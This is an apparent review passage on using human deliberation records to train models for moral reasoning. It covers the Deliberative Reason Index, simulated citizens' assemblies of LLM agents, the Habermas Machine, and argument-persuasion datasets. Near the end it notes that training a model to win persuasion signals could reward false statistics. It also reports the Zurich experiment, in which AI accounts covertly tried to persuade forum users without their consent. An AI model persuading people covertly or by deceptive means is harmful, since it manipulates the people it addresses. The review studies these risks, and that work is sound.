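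Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, a paper on deliberation by language models, gives this formula and states its range as −1 to 1. The upper limit is correct, but scores can fall below −1. For example, if four people agree on every consideration, but two of them rank the policies in exactly the opposite order to the other two, then two pairs have a gap of 0 and four pairs have a gap of 2. The average gap is 8/6, and the DRI is about −1.67.

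The mistake seems to go back to the original formula. Niemeyer and Veri first divide each gap by √2, which gives the pair's distance from a line of perfect consistency on a graph. They then calculate:

DRI = (λ − 2 × average distance) / λ

Here λ is supposed to be the greatest average distance a group could have. They set it to √2/2, or about 0.71, which produces the simpler formula above. But that is the distance for two people who agree completely on the considerations and have unrelated preferences. Two people with opposite preferences would be twice as far from the line. In a footnote, they also lower λ to 0.47 for a group of three, which would reduce the score for Ann, Ben and Cara from 0.6 to 0.4.

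Most real groups score above 0, so the lower limit rarely matters. People who answer at random can also score well above 0, although Niemeyer and Veri say that a score of 0 suggests a complete absence of consistency. Random answers tend to produce correlations close to 0 on both lists, so the gap between the two correlations is small. With 30 considerations, random answers would score about 0.1 on average if there were five policies to rank and nearly 0.4 if there were ten, because chance correlations are weaker in longer lists. A score of 0.4 could therefore be respectable on a survey with five policies but no better than guessing on one with ten.

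Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, found that random answers scored an average of 0.39 in simulated groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. These figures do not apply directly to the index described here, because the simulations correlated survey items across respondents instead of comparing pairs of people. Veri proposes a penalty when both correlations are below 0.2. As printed, the penalty mistakenly shrinks the distances, which would raise the scores it is meant to lower. In Veri's reported results, the corrected scores do fall for random answers but hardly change for most real groups. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, for example, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.52 with the correction, compared with 0.22 to 0.54 without it.

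Developers could instead work out the score expected by chance for each survey. The software package *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), which calculates the index, includes a test that shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data.

### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums in Western countries, on subjects including climate change, energy, genome editing and a bridge. Seventeen were mini-publics and two were groups of stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue. Scores rose in 16 of the 19, and the average change across all participants was a rise of about 0.11. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more rises would happen about once in 450 times.

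The table shows some of the results from *How Deliberation Happens*, including those for both versions of the Swedish experiment Uppsala Speaks and its control group.

| Group | People surveyed | DRI before | DRI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala Speaks, briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala Speaks, group building and mindfulness | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
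| Uppsala Speaks, no deliberation | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 52 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Valsamoggia, Italy | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The Uppsala control group's score fell by 0.12, slightly more than the average rise in the forums, although its members had not deliberated. A single small group's result is therefore weak evidence. Individual scores within a group are not independent, because each pair counts towards both members' scores, so one person's change of mind affects everyone else's score. The pattern across all the forums is more convincing. A second control group, which took a survey about genome editing, changed very little, so answering the same questions twice probably doesn't raise scores by itself.

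Dropout is another complication. Only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated are in the main analysis. At one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left once they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning then improved according to the index. A developer who looked only at the score might conclude that discussion had brought the group together, without knowing that some of the people who disagreed had left.

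### Group building

Niemeyer and colleagues also examined why some forums improved more than others. The best predictor was group building, meaning opening activities that prepare people to deliberate together. The researchers rated it on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, participants barely met before starting. At the third, organisers told them how to deliberate, and at the fourth, participants worked out their own rules. The highest level added mental exercises such as mindfulness training.

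Each step up the scale was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher, and group building appeared to help most with complicated subjects. Longer events did not score higher overall. Scores tended to be lower when a subject was complicated and the forum had a lot of influence over the decision, perhaps because people started arguing strategically to get the policy they wanted.

The evidence for group building comes mostly from comparing forums that also differed in other ways. The Uppsala experiment tested group building more directly. The group that built its own rules and had mindfulness training improved by 0.24, compared with 0.19 for the group that had only a briefing. That is a small difference between small groups, and the mindfulness training could have caused it.

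In 2025, researchers added three Swiss forums to the original 19 and looked for combinations of conditions associated with better or worse results. Scores rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations across the 22 forums, a large increase. They rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. Ordinary citizens improved when the issue was simple and they had real influence over the decision. They also improved at long events with thorough group building, no vote and little influence. Scores tended not to rise when stakeholders had real influence, or when a short event with little group building and little influence included a vote.

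The researchers considered six conditions, which allow 64 combinations if each is either present or absent, so 22 forums are too few to be confident about any one condition. The result for voting is still relevant to training. In Valsamoggia, an improvised vote seems to have led participants to stop exchanging reasons and defend fixed positions. A developer who ends every recorded discussion by asking the group to vote on the nurse's lie might get a clear verdict label but make the discussion worse. Private surveys, like those in a Deliberative Poll, may be less harmful.

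### Consistent reasons and good reasons

The index suits the study of moral reasoning because it scores how well people's reasons match their preferences without requiring anyone to decide which preference is right. A developer could use it to choose recordings from groups whose reasons and preferences came to match more closely, and could do this for the hospice case without taking a side on the lie.

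But the index does not record how people evaluate arguments. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that the track is damaging the reefs, but not how well it supports closing the road. Researchers infer that connection from the pattern of answers. The same pattern could appear if people chose a policy first and then adjusted their opinions to fit it, much as people in the clipboard survey argued for answers they had never given. The Queensland jurors probably did not do this, because their preferences changed much more than their opinions about the considerations. Researchers could make the same check in other forums.

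Social pressure could also raise the score. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it should lower it, because people who conform would agree more about policies without agreeing more about considerations. That is true of a group that starts out equally divided on both, but they also report that many groups start out agreeing more about considerations than about policies. Two people with correlations of 0.6 on considerations and 0 on policies have a gap of 0.6. If one gives in to the other until their policy correlation is also 0.6, the gap disappears, although neither has learned anything.

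The researchers have two better replies. Participants answer the survey in private, so they have little to gain by conforming. Some pairs also became more consistent while still disagreeing about both considerations and policies, which conformity would not easily explain.

The score also depends on who writes the survey. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that both the considerations and the policies must be complete, so that no participant's view is missing. Niemeyer and Veri warn that leaving out an important consideration can make a group's score too low, while vague statements that almost anyone would accept can make it too high. Because the statements come from existing public debate, they will not include a consideration that nobody has raised.

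Even with a perfect survey, a high score would not show that a group's shared reasoning was right. An assembly of ancient Greeks who all believed that some people were natural slaves, and disagreed only about how slaves should live, could score a perfect 1. If one member decided that slavery was wrong but still agreed with the others about almost everything else on the survey, that person's ranking of the policies would no longer fit the group's pattern. The index also scores each participant based on their gaps with everyone else, and the person who objected to slavery would probably score lowest. A developer who put more trust in participants with high scores would give that person's reasons the least weight.

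## Simulations of deliberation by language models

Leike's plan to simulate mini-publics requires models whose answers change after a discussion much as people's do. Researchers have tested this by putting models in groups and surveying them before and after they talk. The models discuss policy fluently and politely, but their answers don't change in the way people's do.

### Five agents at a citizens' assembly

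Flechtner gave groups of five AI agents 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The 11 line-ups used models from five families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two of them mixed families. In two thirds of the 1,980 runs, each agent completed the assembly's DRI survey, spoke in two rounds of discussion, and completed the survey again. In the other third, the agents took the survey twice without talking, which showed how much their answers varied without discussion. Half of the discussion runs used only a short instruction to deliberate. The other half also asked the agents to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus.

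The agents' transcripts averaged 2.939 on AQuA, an automated score from 0 to 4 for qualities such as justification and respect, close to the 2.980 for people at EuroPolis. But the match between the agents' considerations and their preferences, measured by the DRI, improved much less than in the human assemblies. With the fuller instructions the DRI rose by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. With the short instruction, the rise was not reliably different from zero.

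The DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on two topics that are more ethically contested, Swiss healthcare reform and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. No single topic's result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, the nurse's lie is presumably more like the begging question than the bridge question, so the gain may not extend to it.

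The comparison with people isn't quite fair. Many of the citizens had briefings, expert evidence and days of discussion, and in the Queensland jury much of the change came while members were taking in information. The agents had no briefing and spoke twice each. The DRI also has little room to rise when agents start with similar answers, because a pair who agree about everything already have the highest possible score.

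The agents did start out alike. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Agents, short instruction | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| Agents, fuller instructions | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The citizens' views moved closer together, while the agents' views, which started out about a third as diverse, moved slightly apart. Mixing model families raised the agents' initial diversity only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the agents mostly elaborated different parts of a position they already shared. Training data drawn from such discussions would contain few examples of anyone giving up a view.

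### Giving the agents different views

Flechtner also tried to make the agents disagree, in 60 runs on three topics with two models. For each topic, Flechtner sorted real participants' answers into five clusters, had a language model describe each cluster's values, and gave each agent one description as its persona. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI did not improve.

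In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement about preferences rose by 0.104 and agreement about considerations by 0.077. Among the personas, agreement about preferences hardly changed, while agreement about considerations rose by 0.066. Flechtner infers that the personas tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. That doesn't quite follow, because such adjustments should have raised the DRI.

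The design may explain part of the result. The prompt told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the surveys and the discussion, which may have discouraged agents from changing their minds. Each cluster also got one agent regardless of its size. On the energy topic the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so one unusual participant had as much weight as the group of 14.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

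Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, most of them newer, including GPT-6 Sol. The researchers first asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions from national surveys. GPT-6 Sol's answers missed the real results by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The personas were also far too alike. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

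Adding a life story to the basic demographic facts did not bring the answers closer to the public's. This makes Leike's idea of conditioning a model on a page or two about each participant look less promising, although these life stories were synthetic and Leike's information would come from the participants themselves.

The agents then debated in groups of six for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. Jang and colleagues also ran "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as after the debates, so most of the movement did not depend on other agents' arguments. Those arguments had some effect, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start.

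Transcripts of debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well for justification, respect and responsiveness as those in which many did. A developer who selected simulated discussions by their apparent quality could therefore end up with training data in which the arguments had no effect on anyone.

Simulated people can also be far too stubborn. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave two older models the roles of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. Jang and colleagues' results suggest a reason. When they added one line to the prompt restating an agent's starting position, agents went from changing sides about half the time to hardly ever doing so.

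Their hardest test used a real Deliberative Poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from survey records, giving each one a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model. After the debates, a majority of agents favoured halting construction in all six models, and the sealed monologues gave similar results.

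A forecast that repeated the panel's first survey would have missed the final result by about two points. A test on the panellists who changed their minds would have been more informative, but the researchers had no record of how individuals' answers changed between the later surveys.

The researchers did test how agents responded to arguments, by giving each agent the same argument against its current position and varying who had supposedly made it. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the prompt presented it as the agent's own previous statement, 81 to 93 per cent changed sides. An agent that accepts an argument mainly because it is presented as its own is a poor guide to how citizens weigh reasons, although people also care who is speaking, sometimes for good reasons.

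### Training on real meetings

These studies used prompts alone and did not train a model on human deliberation, so they are only indirect evidence about Leike's plan. Fine-tuning on recordings might do better. Merrill and Srivastava (2025) came closer to testing this in *Point of Order*. They fine-tuned three models on 1.72 million words from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, so that each model could imitate particular speakers.

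The simulations became much more lifelike. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 20.37 to 6.64. Crowdworkers who compared short real and simulated excerpts picked the real one 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The simulated meetings also reached votes more often.

However, fine-tuning did not reliably make speakers vote in line with what they had said. In the versions that labelled each contribution by its function, such as proposing a motion, this consistency fell in all three models, from 0.93 to 0.74 for Llama. In the versions without labels, it rose in two models and fell slightly in the third. The scores varied a lot between datasets, so fine-tuning may not have caused the falls, but the results do not show the reliable improvement that Leike's plan needs. Perplexity is also equivalent to validation loss, which Leike expected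 to reflect mainly a speaker's choice of words.

The training may have made it hard for the model to learn anything else, because each example included at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words) of earlier discussion, while the average transcript in each dataset had between about 12,000 and 19,000 tokens. If a councillor changed her mind because of an argument she had heard an hour earlier, the example would have included her new opinion but not the argument. Merrill and Srivastava leave to future work stronger tests of whether simulated groups reach realistic decisions.

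### Questions with checkable answers

Discussion between models makes their answers more accurate on some questions. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room and told them to try to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, judged research papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and predicted World Cup results. In all four tasks, the answers they agreed on were more accurate than the average of their independent answers.

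For the jars, the average of three first guesses was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's agreed answer by a factor of about 2.5. The models' individual estimates also improved after the discussion. Seeing one another's numbers without discussing them helped less.

Groups of three copies of the same model did not benefit, even though they also spent longer on the question. The extra time alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Models from different families probably make different mistakes, so they can correct each other.

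This doesn't contradict Flechtner's results. A jar contains a definite number of discs, so estimates can move towards that number, but when two models disagree about the nurse's lie, there may be no mistake for either to point out. Flechtner's mixed groups were also only about half as diverse as the citizens, and their answers did not converge either. In the hospice case, discussion between models might improve an estimate of how long the man will be well enough to make telephone calls, which matters to the planning argument. It would be much harder to show that discussion had improved their judgement of whether planning matters more than mercy.

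### The Habermas Machine

In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the members of a small group write their opinions, and a language model drafts a statement that they might all endorse. Its data are among the closest existing examples of the records Leike wants, because thousands of people explained their views and then evaluated a text that responded to them.

Bakker and colleagues built the first version in 2022. Participants wrote short opinions on British political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted group statements, and each participant rated every draft from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality. The researchers fine-tuned this model on drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6. They trained a reward model on the agreement ratings to predict, from a person's written opinion, which of two statements that person would prefer.

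For a new question q, the system drafts 16 statements and picks the statement y with the highest average predicted agreement:

score(y) = (1/n) × Σ r(q, opinion of person i, y)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and r is the reward model's prediction for each person. If four people's predicted scores are 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5, 5 and 5 for another, the first wins with an average of 5.75 to 5. Under a rule that protected the most dissatisfied member, the second would win. Bakker and colleagues tried both kinds of rule and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. With the averaging rule, participants preferred the system's best statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65 per cent of the time.

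*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version, which replaces the average with a simulated ranked-choice election and lets participants criticise the winning statement before the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56 to 44 per cent. The mediators were other participants working for a bonus, not professionals.

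Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change when people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so exposure to other views alone does not explain the effect of the group statements. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results.

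These are good results for a mediator, but they do not show that it learned how people reason. Its reward model learned which statements a person with a given opinion would endorse. Suppose the group discussing the hospice is given the statement "The nurse should be kind and should respect what the patient wants to know." Ann might endorse it because it permits telling the truth, Ben because it permits the lie, and Cara because it sounds sensible. A high score would not show whether any of them thought the planning argument was strong. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later discussion of the system, acknowledges that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the substance of people's opinions in favour of combining them fairly.

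Flechtner makes the related objection that the participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the system may have found wording that offended nobody. Giving the participants a DRI survey before and after would help distinguish the two.

The separate quality ratings are closer to argument evaluations than the agreement ratings are. Tessler and colleagues asked participants to judge the quality of each statement's argument regardless of their own opinion. The 2022 experiments give some evidence that people can do this. When the system left out some participants' opinions without telling them, they rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower than participants whose opinions it had used, but there was no clear difference in quality ratings. Bakker and colleagues warn, however, that people may still base their quality ratings on whether they agree, and Tessler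 and colleagues found that a statement's length affected both ratings. A developer could train a second reward model on the quality ratings, with the rater's opinion and the statement's length as inputs, and test whether it predicts anything that the agreement model does not.

The written critiques may be even more useful, because in them people explain what is wrong with a draft. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to fine-tune models to stand in for individual participants, and they conclude that the approach is feasible. They argue that a representative should lead the mediator to a final statement that the group would value as much as the one the person's own critique would have produced, even if the wording of the critique differs. By that standard, a difference in style is harmless, but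 a missing "not" is a serious error if it changes the result. However, two critiques that give quite different reasons could also count as equally good if they led to the same statement. Participants also never saw one another's opinions or critiques, so a model trained on the records could learn how someone responds to a mediator's draft but not how one citizen persuades another.

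## Collections of arguments and the records of who accepted them

A few websites record when one user changes another's mind in an argument. Researchers have collected these records and have also paid crowdworkers to compare or rate tens of thousands of arguments. Together these sources provide a large supply of argument-acceptance data, meaning records of which arguments people rated highly, chose over others or were persuaded by. Such data cost much less than a deliberative poll and include the full text of each argument. But people accept arguments for many reasons besides their quality, and a model trained on the raw records would learn those reasons too.

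### Argument mining

A program first has to find the arguments in a long discussion. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) defines this task, argument mining, as detecting claims, premises and evidence in a text and working out how they relate, especially which ones support or attack others. A program might divide the text into segments, label each one and then link them.

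Suppose someone posts this comment about the nurse in the hospice: "She should tell him the truth. He has only a few days left, and he can't plan them if he thinks he'll be home by spring. People say the truth would just frighten him, but he's the one who asked."

| Segment | Label | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She should tell him the truth | Claim | |
| 2. He has only a few days left | Premise | Supports 1, together with 3 |
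| 3. He can't plan them if he thinks he'll be home by spring | Premise | Supports 1, together with 2 |
| 4. The truth would just frighten him | Objection | Attacks 1 |
| 5. He's the one who asked | Reply | Attacks 4 |

The comment never states its main moral premise, that dying people should be able to decide how to spend their last days. Researchers use the term "warrant" for an unstated link between a reason and a claim. Someone who thinks mercy matters more could accept every fact in the comment and still support the lie. A program that extracted only the written segments would therefore miss what the two sides disagree about.

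Some datasets address this gap. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) labels the values that arguments appeal to, which for this comment might be something like independence. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a model chooses between two possible warrants or writes one.

ArgBench combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks, which cover mining arguments, judging their quality, identifying which side they take, reasoning about them and writing new ones. Ajjour and colleagues tested ten open models and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Even with a few examples in the prompt, the models averaged only 0.486 out of 1 on tasks such as identifying an argument's side. Fine-tuning on other tasks gave them only a limited ability to handle a new one. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) describes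 this problem in its subtitle: models "learn datasets, not arguments". *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, found that the GPT family did better than Llama and DeepSeek.

### Replies that changed someone's view

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, has the best-known record of arguments that changed someone's view. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of explanation and accepts that it may be wrong. Other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why their view changed.

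Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected more than 20,000 of these discussions. They matched each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one who had answered the same post in similar words, then trained simple models to pick the winner from the text. Counting the words in each challenger's first reply picked the winner about 60 per cent of the time, because longer replies tended to win. Comparing the reply's vocabulary with the original post's raised this to about 65 per cent. Successful replies had more words in common with the post because they were longer, but a smaller proportion of their content words appeared in it, possibly because they raised new considerations. They also used calmer language and more links.

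To remove the effect of length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to match the shorter one. Word count then did no better than guessing, but the vocabulary comparison was still right about 64 per cent of the time. The wording therefore had predictive value beyond length, although the researchers do not claim that any of these features caused people to change their minds.

The lack of a delta is weak evidence that an argument failed. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and early replies also had an advantage among people new to the forum. A late reply might make an excellent point to someone who had already been convinced by an earlier reply, and a model trained on the deltas would count the late reply as a failure.

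The posters' explanations may be more useful to a developer than the deltas, because posters use them to identify the point that changed their minds. Tan and colleagues did not use these explanations in their models. Like other stated reasons, the explanations may be wrong, but a developer could check whether the reply contains the point that the poster mentions.

### Comparisons and ratings by crowdworkers

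For *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) paid about 3,900 crowdworkers to compare 16,927 pairs of arguments from two debate websites. Both arguments in a pair defended the same answer to the same question. The researchers chose this design because they expected workers to struggle to set aside their beliefs on subjects such as faith and sexuality. Five workers judged each pair, and each wrote a short reason for their choice. The reasons often praised an argument for its facts, examples or clear logic.

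The better of two models picked the more convincing argument 78 per cent of the time on questions it had not seen. The best-ranked worker for each pair did so about 93 per cent of the time, a figure that overstates how well a typical worker would do. The model did no worse on moral subjects, averaging about 79 per cent on the debates about abortion, gay marriage, pornography, spanking children and what to do about a spouse who has committed murder.

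The workers' choices were also fairly consistent. After excluding ties and unreliable judgements, Habernal and Gurevych had to drop about 9 per cent of the remaining pairs to remove circular preferences. A single ranking therefore fits most of these choices, at least among arguments on the same side.

IBM, which had built a machine that debated a champion human debater, needed ratings of individual arguments. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) describes how Gretz, Friedman and colleagues collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, including capital punishment. Ten crowdworkers read each argument and said whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech.

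They rarely agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa for agreement between workers was 0.83 when they identified which side an argument was on, but only 0.12 when they judged its quality. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.12 would mean that two workers agreed 56 per cent of the time.

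Averages are more reliable than single judgements. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten workers into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. By a standard formula, the scores of two groups of ten should correlate at about 0.59. On topics it had not seen, the best model, based on an early language model called BERT, produced scores that correlated at 0.52 with the ten workers' average. It therefore predicted that average nearly as well as another ten workers would have. An argument's length correlated at only 0.21 with its score, partly because the researchers had limited arguments to 210 characters.

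It is less clear what the model had learned to predict. Three experts graded 100 of the arguments on ten aspects of quality. The arguments with the highest and lowest scores differed most in how relevant they were to the issue and how persuasive they were, and an argument can be both relevant and persuasive even if one of its premises is false.

The scoring method also favours conventional judgement. In one version, each worker's vote counts in proportion to how often that worker agreed with others:

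score = total reliability of workers who approved / total reliability of all workers

This reduces the influence of people who answer carelessly, but also of people who judge moral arguments carefully by an unusual standard, since they disagree with the others too.

### How much depends on the reader

On debate.org, two users debated a claim and other users voted. Voters gave their own position before and after the debate, and said which debater had argued more convincingly, behaved better, used more reliable sources, and had better spelling and grammar. Many also listed their politics and religion on their profiles. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes to compare the effect of these beliefs with that of the debaters' language.

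One test was to predict which debater each voter would give more points in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Predictions based on features of the language, such as rhetorical questions and politeness, were correct 59.6 per cent of the time. Predictions based only on which debater shared the voter's ideology were correct 80.4 per cent of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81.8 per cent.

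Without information about the voters, a better language model could not have closed this gap, because it would have had to make the same prediction for everyone who voted on a debate. Since voters disagreed, even the best such predictions would have been right only about 75 per cent of the time.

Language mattered more when Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their position and predicted which debater had convinced them. In debates about religion between an atheist and a Christian, language and shared religion were equally good predictors, at 65.4 per cent. The table compares the two tests across debates on all subjects.

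| What the model predicted | From the voter's beliefs | From language |
|---|---|---|
| Which debater got more points | 74.0% | 56.9% |
| Which debater changed the voter's position | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The tests are not directly comparable, because the test of points used political opponents and the test of changed positions used religious ones. Still, the difference suggests that a developer can learn more about arguments from people who changed their minds than from points, because voters may just give points to their own side. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have rewarded a fellow liberal or Christian without paying much attention to the argument.

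In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) studied personality as well as prior beliefs. Crowdworkers completed a short personality test and used a slider to mark their views on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. They then read a balanced summary, a factual exchange or an emotional one, and marked their views again. The balanced summaries had the largest effect. A model predicted how people's views would change more accurately when it was also given information about their personality, especially after emotional exchanges, where its score rose from 0.44 to 0.56 out of 1. For factual exchanges it rose only from 0.46 to 0.49.

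The size of the changes is hard to interpret. People with extreme views moved by an average of 0.43 points and others by 0.51, apparently counting movement in either direction. Some movement would appear even if people had read nothing, because hardly anyone can put a slider back in exactly the same place, and the researchers had no comparison group to measure how much.

### Current models as judges of persuasion

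Newer models understand arguments far better than these early systems did, but they are still poor at predicting which arguments convince people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. The models saw one reply at a time, played the original poster and said whether the reply had changed their view.

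The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from a kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had earned deltas, so GPT-5.5 was right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, but they all agreed with one another much more than with people. A developer who used several models to check each other's predictions could easily mistake their shared errors for confirmation.

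Length was the strongest predictor of a reply's success with both people and models. People were more often convinced by replies that used new vocabulary or assertive wording. Models favored replies that stayed close to the original post, and assertive wording had no clear effect on them. They also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility.

Moral questions don't seem to be especially hard for the models. Chen and colleagues classified about 45 per cent of the posts as claims about value, and the models agreed with people about as well on these as on claims about facts or policy. But the value category also includes judgements of merit and importance, so a difference on moral questions alone might not show up.

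The models had no special training for this test, so one trained on deltas might do better, though deltas are an imperfect record of persuasion. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), a language model rates arguments on features such as how interesting and shareable they are, and a second program uses the ratings to predict whether the arguments will persuade people. This may work well for detecting influence campaigns, but an argument about the hospice could be interesting and shareable without giving the nurse a good reason to act.

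*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) examines how often people reverse their judgement of a moral dilemma when a model argues against it, and whether age, cognitive functioning and trust in AI affect how often they do. Earlier studies had usually presented the model's view as advice. Trust is particularly important for training because someone who defers to the AI out of trust could leave exactly the same record as someone who weighed the argument.

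### Separating the argument from the reader

Counting how many people accepted each argument has the same flaw as using raw laboratory ratings, because a weak argument can be accepted more often if most readers already agree with its conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people read a weak argument for telling the man in the hospice the truth and a strong argument for the merciful lie. If most of them already oppose the lie, more of them may accept the weak argument.

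| Reader's prior view | Number of readers | Accept the weak argument for telling him | Accept the strong argument for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the lie | 700 | 70% | 35% |
| Supports the lie | 300 | 20% | 85% |
| All readers | 1,000 | 55% | 50% |

The weak argument wins by 55 to 50 per cent. Yet the strong one does better among its own supporters (85 per cent against 70) and among its opponents (35 against 20). A developer who knows each reader's prior view can give the two groups equal weight:

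score(argument) = ½ × P(accept | reader agrees) + ½ × P(accept | reader disagrees)

After this correction, the strong argument scores higher, at 60 per cent to 45. The correction assumes that people on both sides are equally biased. If supporters of the lie are more generous to arguments they agree with than opponents are, they will inflate the score of the argument for lying.

Habernal and Gurevych's design avoids that problem by comparing arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose a reader's opinion of an argument is its quality q plus a bonus b for reaching a conclusion the reader likes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the reader prefers argument 1 to argument 2 is:

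σ((q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b)) = σ(q₁ − q₂)

The bonus cancels out, whatever its size. But these comparisons only rank arguments within each side. They could identify the best argument for telling the man the truth and the best for lying to him, but not which is stronger, and the nurse needs to know that. A developer could use pairs from the same side to learn what readers value in an argument, then use comparisons between sides, along with each reader's prior view, to connect the two rankings.

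The reader's verdict on the lie may not capture everything that matters either, because a religious reader and a secular one might both oppose it but prefer different arguments against it. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) addresses this with a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. For persuasion, the method can separate an argument's general popularity from how well it suits a particular reader. Allowing for general popularity improved the predictions, which the paper takes as evidence that some elements of style appeal to everyone. A high popularity score could therefore reflect good style as easily as good reasoning.

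To separate style from reasoning, researchers need to change one without changing the other. Cutting long replies short, as Tan and colleagues did, may also remove some of their reasons. It would be better to write two versions of each argument, one brief and one padded with words that add no reasons. If more people accept the padded version, they show rhetorical susceptibility, the tendency to accept an argument for features that do not bear on whether it supports its conclusion. Researchers could test confident wording in the same way. Penalising length itself would be a mistake, because a longer argument may contain more good reasons.

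ChangeMyView posters have already said they are open to persuasion, debate.org voters chose which debates to judge, and Gretz and colleagues used workers selected partly for agreeing with others in earlier tasks, so none of these groups is a fair sample of the public. A developer could instead recruit people at random and assign the arguments at random.

After every adjustment for beliefs, length and style, an argument with a false statistic would still score highly if the statistic fooled supporters and opponents of the lie equally. To detect this, researchers would need to plant flaws in arguments and ask readers how well the reasons support the conclusion. Readers were not asked that question in any of the collections described here. Training a model to win deltas would not discourage it from using false statistics. Debate experiments test this risk more directly.

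### The University of Zurich's experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich fine-tuned a persuasive model on replies that had earned deltas, and tested it on ChangeMyView users without their knowledge or consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on the forum, according to The Decoder. The fine-tuned model wrote some of them. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

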